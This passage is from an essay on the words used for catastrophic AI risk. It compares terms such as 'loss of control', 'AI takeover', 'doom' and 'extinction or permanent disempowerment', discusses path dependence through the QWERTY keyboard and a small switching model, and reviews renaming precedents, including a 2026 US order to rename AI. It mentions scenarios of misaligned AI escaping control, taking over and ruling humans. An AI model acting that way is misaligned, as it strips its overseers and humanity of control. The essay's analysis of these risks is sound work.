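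A harder problem is that "loss of control" leaves out some of the dangers. A dictator's obedient AI is under someone's control, which is presumably why Bengio listed concentration of power separately. In the made-up example from earlier, the term would cover the 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover but not the 5 per cent chance of a human tyranny. It would also leave out terrorists who used an obedient AI to design a plague. Documents differ on whether it covers people who slowly hand over their power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control", but the Safety Report discusses this mostly under another heading.

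### Takeover and doom

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who discuss loss of control typically have in mind a takeover by capable, misaligned AI. They could call it "AI takeover", which is the plainest of these terms because it names both the event and who is responsible.

However, readers can't tell from "takeover" what would happen to them afterwards, or how bad it would be. Greenblatt expected extinction in only about a quarter of takeovers, while Soares thinks nearly everyone would die. Campaigners can use the word to warn about the event without settling that dispute. "Takeover" also usually refers to companies, and people say that AI is "taking over" when they mean that chatbots are everywhere. "AI takes over the world" is clearer but sounds like a film plot. Sanders and Casar chose "disempowerment" instead in the summary of their bill. "Takeover" also leaves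 out human tyranny and, as most people use it, a gradual handover of power.

"Doom" is shorter still and conveys scale better than any of the other terms, but hardly any official would put it in a law. *Stop talking about p(doom)* also argues that the word has become a badge for one side of the debate about AI. Opponents can dismiss everyone who worries about extinction as "doomers", and some of those people use a high p(doom) to show which group they belong to. The post describes itself as "complete speculation" based on many arguments on Twitter. One commenter objected that the belief itself is a much stronger badge than the word. If that is right, a campaigner who says "extinction" will still sound like a doomer to people who find the whole idea ridiculous.

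Another commenter described how "doom" can create a false disagreement about the future. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90 per cent, meaning disempowerment, and Bob says that his is 5 per cent, meaning extinction. Both think disempowerment very likely, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. They actually disagree about values, because Bob thinks AI is worth building even if it leads to disempowerment. A third commenter recommended naming "human extinction, AI takeover, or whatever other concrete negative outcome" the speaker has in mind.

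### Existential safety

Andrew Critch's term "existential safety" names something people want rather than something they fear. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, by jbkjr, quotes Critch's comparison with a car. Ordinary safety means the car doesn't crash, and existential safety means "humanity doesn't crash".

Critch uses the phrase only for preventing extinction, though it sounds as broad as "existential risk". He gives other very large dangers a separate name, partly so that people working on them don't have to argue about whether an outcome is worse than extinction. Burden and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, so it is now ambiguous in the same way as "existential risk".

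Critch's term is broader than "takeover" because it doesn't assume that a single AI attacks. He thinks extinction is more likely to come from many AI systems, each doing what its owner wants, whose combined side effects destroy the conditions people need to live. Pollution arises in a similar way, since few people want dirty air but many want to drive. A campaign for existential safety could include this danger without having to identify an attacker.

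"Existential safety" would still need an explanation of "existential". On a leaflet, it could easily sound like a kind of therapy, and "safety" by itself suggests seat belts more than human survival. Officials may not adopt the term either, as Krueger's experience at the British government's AI safety institute suggests.

### Joining two outcomes

A campaigner can also name two outcomes, as in "extinction or permanent disempowerment". The table compares what this phrase covers with what three of the single terms cover, using the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" and the Safety Report's definition of "loss of control".

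| Outcome | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | AI takeover | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use obedient AI to kill everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI rules over survivors for ever | Only with enough injuries or lost property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People gradually and permanently hand power to AI | Probably not | Yes, in its "passive" form | Usually not | Yes |
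| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule for ever | Only in some cases | No | No | Arguably, though the ruler is human |
| An AI-run cyberattack does $2 billion of damage | Yes | Only if regaining control is extremely costly | No | No |

The joined phrase covers nearly all the permanent disasters and excludes the cyberattack. It is also easier to defend than "extinction" alone, because the chance of at least one of two outcomes can't be lower than the chance of either one. In the made-up example, the campaigner could cite 20 per cent instead of the 10 per cent for extinction, or 25 per cent if human tyranny counts as disempowerment. Someone who believes a few people would always survive could still take the warning seriously.

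But the "or" doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Someone who sees a 24 per cent chance of disempowerment and a 1 per cent chance of extinction could use the same phrase as someone with the opposite forecast. Readers will probably remember the more frightening outcome, and a critic may suspect that the campaigner included it for that reason. Giving a separate figure for each outcome, as Nesov proposes, would answer this criticism.

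The existing joined phrases vary widely in quality. The survey of AI researchers used "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is careful but 12 words long. Samuel Marks's "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" is half as long but vaguer. The Safety Report's "marginalisation" sounds too mild, since people usually apply it to groups within a society. Anthropic's "catastrophic or existential risks" joins two terms that both need explaining. Sanders and Casar's "destroy or disempower humanity" is probably the best of these for officials because it has only four words, two of them verbs.

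Length matters less in a sentence than in a headline. Adding "or permanent disempowerment" to the 2023 statement would have lengthened it only from 22 words to 25. However, some people willing to sign a warning about extinction might have objected to including disempowerment. In a headline, "extinction or permanent disempowerment" takes up 38 characters, compared with 15 for "extinction risk", and many readers would have to think about the word "disempowerment".

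Plain verbs solve most of that problem. "AI could kill us all or rule us for ever" is only one character longer than "AI poses an extinction risk to humanity".

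## Can an established term be replaced?

One objection to "extinction risk" is that, whatever its merits, it comes too late to replace "existential risk", which has been in use for more than twenty years and appears in book titles, institute names and a federal statute. It is easier for campaigners to change their own wording than everyone else's. Economists call this kind of problem path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to persist because others have built on it, even when a better option exists. They often cite the keyboard layout as an example.

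### How QWERTY won

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper tended to jam during fast typing, and the typist couldn't see the jam without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row so that salesmen could impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

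QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with only about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors had found ways to eliminate jams, and some rival machines used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers who bought QWERTY machines could hire typists who already knew the layout, and learning it let typists work for more employers. Each new user made the layout more attractive to the next. Typists found it hard to unlearn their skill, whereas manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

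Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studies the general case, in which a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it. Economists call this "increasing returns". He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. The winning side needn't be the better one, and nobody could have predicted which side would win. Offering a few drivers a small reward to change sides would achieve nothing, because they would be driving into oncoming traffic.

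He then adds people with different tastes. Suppose half of all new writers on AI prefer "existential risk" and half prefer "extinction risk", and each would use the other term only if it led by more than ten users. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Eventually one term leads by more than ten. From then on, even writers who prefer the other term adopt it, so its lead can only grow. An early run of a dozen Bostrom readers could make "existential risk" the term for everyone who came later. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can strengthen this effect, since people may choose what they think others will choose.

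### Was the old keyboard any worse?

David believed that the market had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's later layout and gained enough speed to repay the cost within ten days of full-time work. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's design. It judged QWERTY about as good as any alternative. Three ergonomic studies put the average advantage of Dvorak's layout at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, far below the 20 to 40 per cent Apple advertised in the 1980s.

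An article on FindLaw, a legal website, gives a stricter test for harmful lock-in: a better alternative must exist, people must know about it, and switching must not cost much. If switching costs more than it gains, keeping the existing standard is sensible. In the abstract of the later *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David accepts part of this, describing path dependence as neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A standard can therefore succeed by accident and still be good.

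Likewise, Bostrom happened to choose "existential" in 2002 and others followed, but that doesn't show that they chose badly. Researchers need a term that covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction, and "existential risk" may serve them about as well as any other. The case against the term is stronger for leaflets, whose readers have never learned the researchers' definition.

### What keeps a word in place

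Words share some of the features that David found in keyboards. A student who searches for "existential risk" will find the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the work of Bostrom and Ord. A search for "extinction risk" also brings up a large literature on endangered species such as frogs and orchids, because conservation biologists have long used the phrase. When a new paper uses "existential risk", its readers can trace the earlier work on these dangers, which gives the next author a reason to use the term too.

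Replacing an established term is similar to changing a railway's gauge, the width of its track. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* reports that new lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, and that established lines rarely change unless their neighbours do. But while a train built for one gauge can't simply run on another, a writer can use both terms in one sentence and define each, adding perhaps ten words. This makes vocabulary much easier to change than track, but it also makes it easier to leave the change incomplete, with both terms still in use.

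The abbreviation "x-risk" complicates a change of term because it could stand for either one. In *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charlie_Guthmann suspected that people sometimes say "x-risk" when they mean extinction because they want something short. The post proposed a separate label for extinction, such as "e-risk", "d-risk" for death or disappearance, or "a-risk" for annihilation. The first commenter asked what was wrong with "x-risk", since it was already "pretty well established". Another commenter pointed out that it stands for existential risk, which covers more than extinction.

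Greg Colbourn then wrote that "x-risk" should go on meaning extinction risk, before noticing that it had never officially meant that and admitting he had fallen for "the original confusion". He suggested making that meaning official and using "ex-risk" for existential risk. Guthmann liked this, partly because one can hear the x in "extinction", though "ex-risk" can sound like a former risk.

Other commenters didn't want a new label. Matt Sharp thought acronyms often create needless barriers for readers. G Gordon Worley III objected that a separate label for extinction would make one part of existential risk seem more important than the whole. Guthmann replied that a clearer label might equally help people give extinction less attention. None of the proposals seems to have caught on.

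A thread with so few commenters can't represent a whole community, but it shows one way a familiar abbreviation can survive disagreement about its meaning. Both groups can keep saying "x-risk" without noticing that they disagree, so neither feels much need for a replacement. The same ambiguity would make Colbourn's change easy, because people could keep the abbreviation. But anyone who learned only the new meaning would misunderstand older papers that use the term.

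### When is it worth switching?

A small model with made-up numbers shows why people might stay with a term that they would all be glad to abandon. Let *s* be the share of a speaker's peers who say "extinction". Someone who says "existential" gains 1 − *s*, the share of peers who use the same word. Someone who says "extinction" gains *s*, plus 0.3 because the word is clearer. Switching pays when

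*s* + 0.3 > 1 − *s*

which means that *s* must be above 0.35. The first person to switch falls from 1 to 0.3, because nobody else is using the new term. Until 35 per cent have switched, each further person would lose by joining them. Yet if everyone switched, each would gain 1.3 instead of 1.

In game theory terms, everyone saying "existential" is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing alone. It isn't Pareto-efficient, because another arrangement would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes, describes users of an old technology in the same terms, and adds that these users are no longer stuck if the gain from the new technology is larger than the cost of switching.

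The result changes if speakers care less about their peers. Let *w* be the weight they give to peers' usage, which was 1 in the first version:

*w* × *s* + 0.3 > *w* × (1 − *s*)

A campaigner who writes for strangers might have a *w* of only 0.1, since strangers don't know what the researchers say. Before anyone else has switched, this campaigner gains 0.1 from "existential" and 0.3 from "extinction", so should switch at once.

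| Share of peers who say "extinction" | Researcher says "existential" | Researcher says "extinction" | Campaigner says "existential" | Campaigner says "extinction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.335 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Campaigners might then lead the researchers to switch too. If 40 per cent of all speakers mainly address the public, they switch immediately and take the share past 35 per cent. But this works only if researchers count campaigners as peers. If they look only at other researchers, they still see a share of zero and have no reason to switch, so the two terms can coexist indefinitely. This looks rather like the present situation, in which Krueger chooses a term to suit each audience.

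The bonus of 0.3 is the weakest assumption, at least for researchers. They already know both terms, so "extinction" may be no clearer to them. With a bonus of zero, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and nobody gains from a complete switch. If the narrower word makes their work harder, the bonus is negative. At −0.1, the threshold is 55 per cent, and a complete switch would leave each researcher with 0.9, worse off than before. Liebowitz and Margolis would presumably want evidence for the bonus before accepting that anyone is trapped.

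### Renaming by drift and by decision

"Friendly AI" is the closest precedent, because it comes from the same small community and nobody had the authority to abolish it. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase from about 2001 for AI that would stay beneficial to people as it grew more powerful. By 2014 his institute was writing about "aligning" superintelligence with human interests, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell was using the term "value alignment". The new word suited academic papers better, since "friendly" suggests good manners. Companies later set up alignment teams, and "Friendly AI" now sounds dated.

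The field was tiny at the time. If 40 people write regularly about a subject, 14 of them make up the model's 35 per cent, and a few influential authors can persuade the rest to follow. "Existential risk" now has thousands of users, including some in governments, so a similar drift would probably take longer.

In May 2019 *The Guardian*'s editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, introduced a style guide that preferred "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming". She could make this change only for her own newspaper, and even there she didn't ban the old terms. The newspaper writes for the public, so it could switch without waiting for scientists, as the campaigner in the model could.

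The new vocabulary spread, and Oxford Dictionaries made "climate emergency" its word of the year that November. But the House of Commons had declared a climate emergency about two weeks before the newspaper's change, so *The Guardian* was at least partly following an existing shift. "Climate change" is still a common term, and the more urgent names did not make people more willing to act in the experiments described earlier.

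The British government had more control over the name of its AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its website and staff could adopt the new name at once, and the initials stayed the same. The government also said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Because the new name came with a narrower remit, it is hard to tell how much difference the word alone made. The institute kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and people outside it kept calling the field "AI safety".

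### What happened when a president renamed AI

The most ambitious attempt so far began on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". His executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text. Trump later called people who kept the old term "the enemy".

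Even a president can't order everyone to use a new term. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that the government may standardise its employees' official language but can't dictate the words of journalists, companies or the public. It adds that federal employees can still say "artificial intelligence" when they speak for themselves.

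Officials inside the government have mostly complied, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same departmental pages. The State Department called one programme its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then later used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, the congressman who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term for AI in general.

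Usage outside the agencies has changed much less. A *Washington Post* analysis, reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, found that only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new wording. In several hours of Federal Reserve panel discussions, speakers said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk switched to the new wording on their companies' earnings calls, but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet did not, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Over a month, people in all 50 states searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more than "super intelligence", according to a CNN analyst cited in The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*.

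The president's allies sometimes accept his new names. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* reports that almost all of them adopted "Gulf of America" when he renamed the Gulf of Mexico. Perhaps the difference is that few politicians need to discuss the Gulf often. Someone who writes about AI every week needs colleagues, readers and search engines to recognise the subject. "Superintelligence" also already had a narrower meaning that doesn't fit most of the technology covered by the order.

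The order is only about two months old, so these habits could still change. For now, it suggests that controlling the wording of official documents gives little control over ordinary speech. Campaigners who prefer "extinction risk" have less authority, since they can't tell government departments which term to use, but they have the advantage that the public already knows the word "extinction."

### What a change would cost

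The order doesn't require agencies to change old regulations, contracts or grants, so anyone researching federal AI policy will have to search for one name in documents from before the order and another in many later ones. Replacing "existential" with "extinction" would cause the same problem on a smaller scale, and writers could reduce it by including both terms in an abstract or keyword list.

Replacing a term causes more problems in surveys. The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI, but it now uses the term "Super Intelligence" in the question, with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the responses collected from 19 October to 1 November, 13.9 per cent of businesses said they didn't know, up from 9.6 per cent in the previous survey. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 per cent, and the share answering "yes" hardly changed. The new name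 may have confused people, but nobody has established this, and the published files don't show when the wording changed or whether the results are comparable. If pollsters switched between "extinction risk" and "existential risk", it could be similarly unclear whether different results reflected a change in opinion or only the new wording.

The order at least keeps the old meaning, because it defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. An editor can swap the terms without changing whether a sentence is true. But "extinction" and "existential" aren't interchangeable, and swapping them throughout *The Precipice* would repeat the mistake that journalists have made with Ord's one-in-six estimate. Researchers who switched would have to reconsider every estimate, and would still need a name for the outcomes that people survive. That extra work can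 outweigh the benefit. In the model, a one-off penalty of 0.2 per researcher raises the threshold from 35 to 45 per cent, and a penalty above 0.3 leaves researchers worse off even if they all switch.

People may also suspect that a new name is spin. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos dismisses the enthusiasm for grander names as "just marketing". Bad timing can also make a new name look absurd. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a November briefing held after officials had halted flights across the United States. When a reporter asked whether AI might be responsible, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix thought Mullin might have been joking, but social media users mocked him for it.

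A campaign that switched from "existential" to "extinction" could face a similar suspicion, that it did so because the old word was not frightening enough. It could answer that "extinction" makes a narrower claim, but the suspicion would be justified if it changed the word in its headline and kept its old estimate of existential risk.

Finally, a replacement can also lose its meaning. "AI safety" lost its focus on extinction, and "alignment" has broadened too. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" for training a language model to follow instructions, and some researchers complained that such work did little to prevent a catastrophe. Sanders and Casar now want to ban "superintelligence", while federal agencies use almost the same word for any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards a human goal, a definition broad enough to include a spam filter.

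"Extinction" may keep its meaning longer than "existential", because anyone can ask whether a given outcome would leave people alive. Its ordinary meaning also long predates the AI debate, so a company can't easily redefine it. But people already speak of an "extinction-level event" for a business or an industry. If that use became as common as talk of baseball's "existential crisis", campaigners would have to say "human extinction", as many already do.
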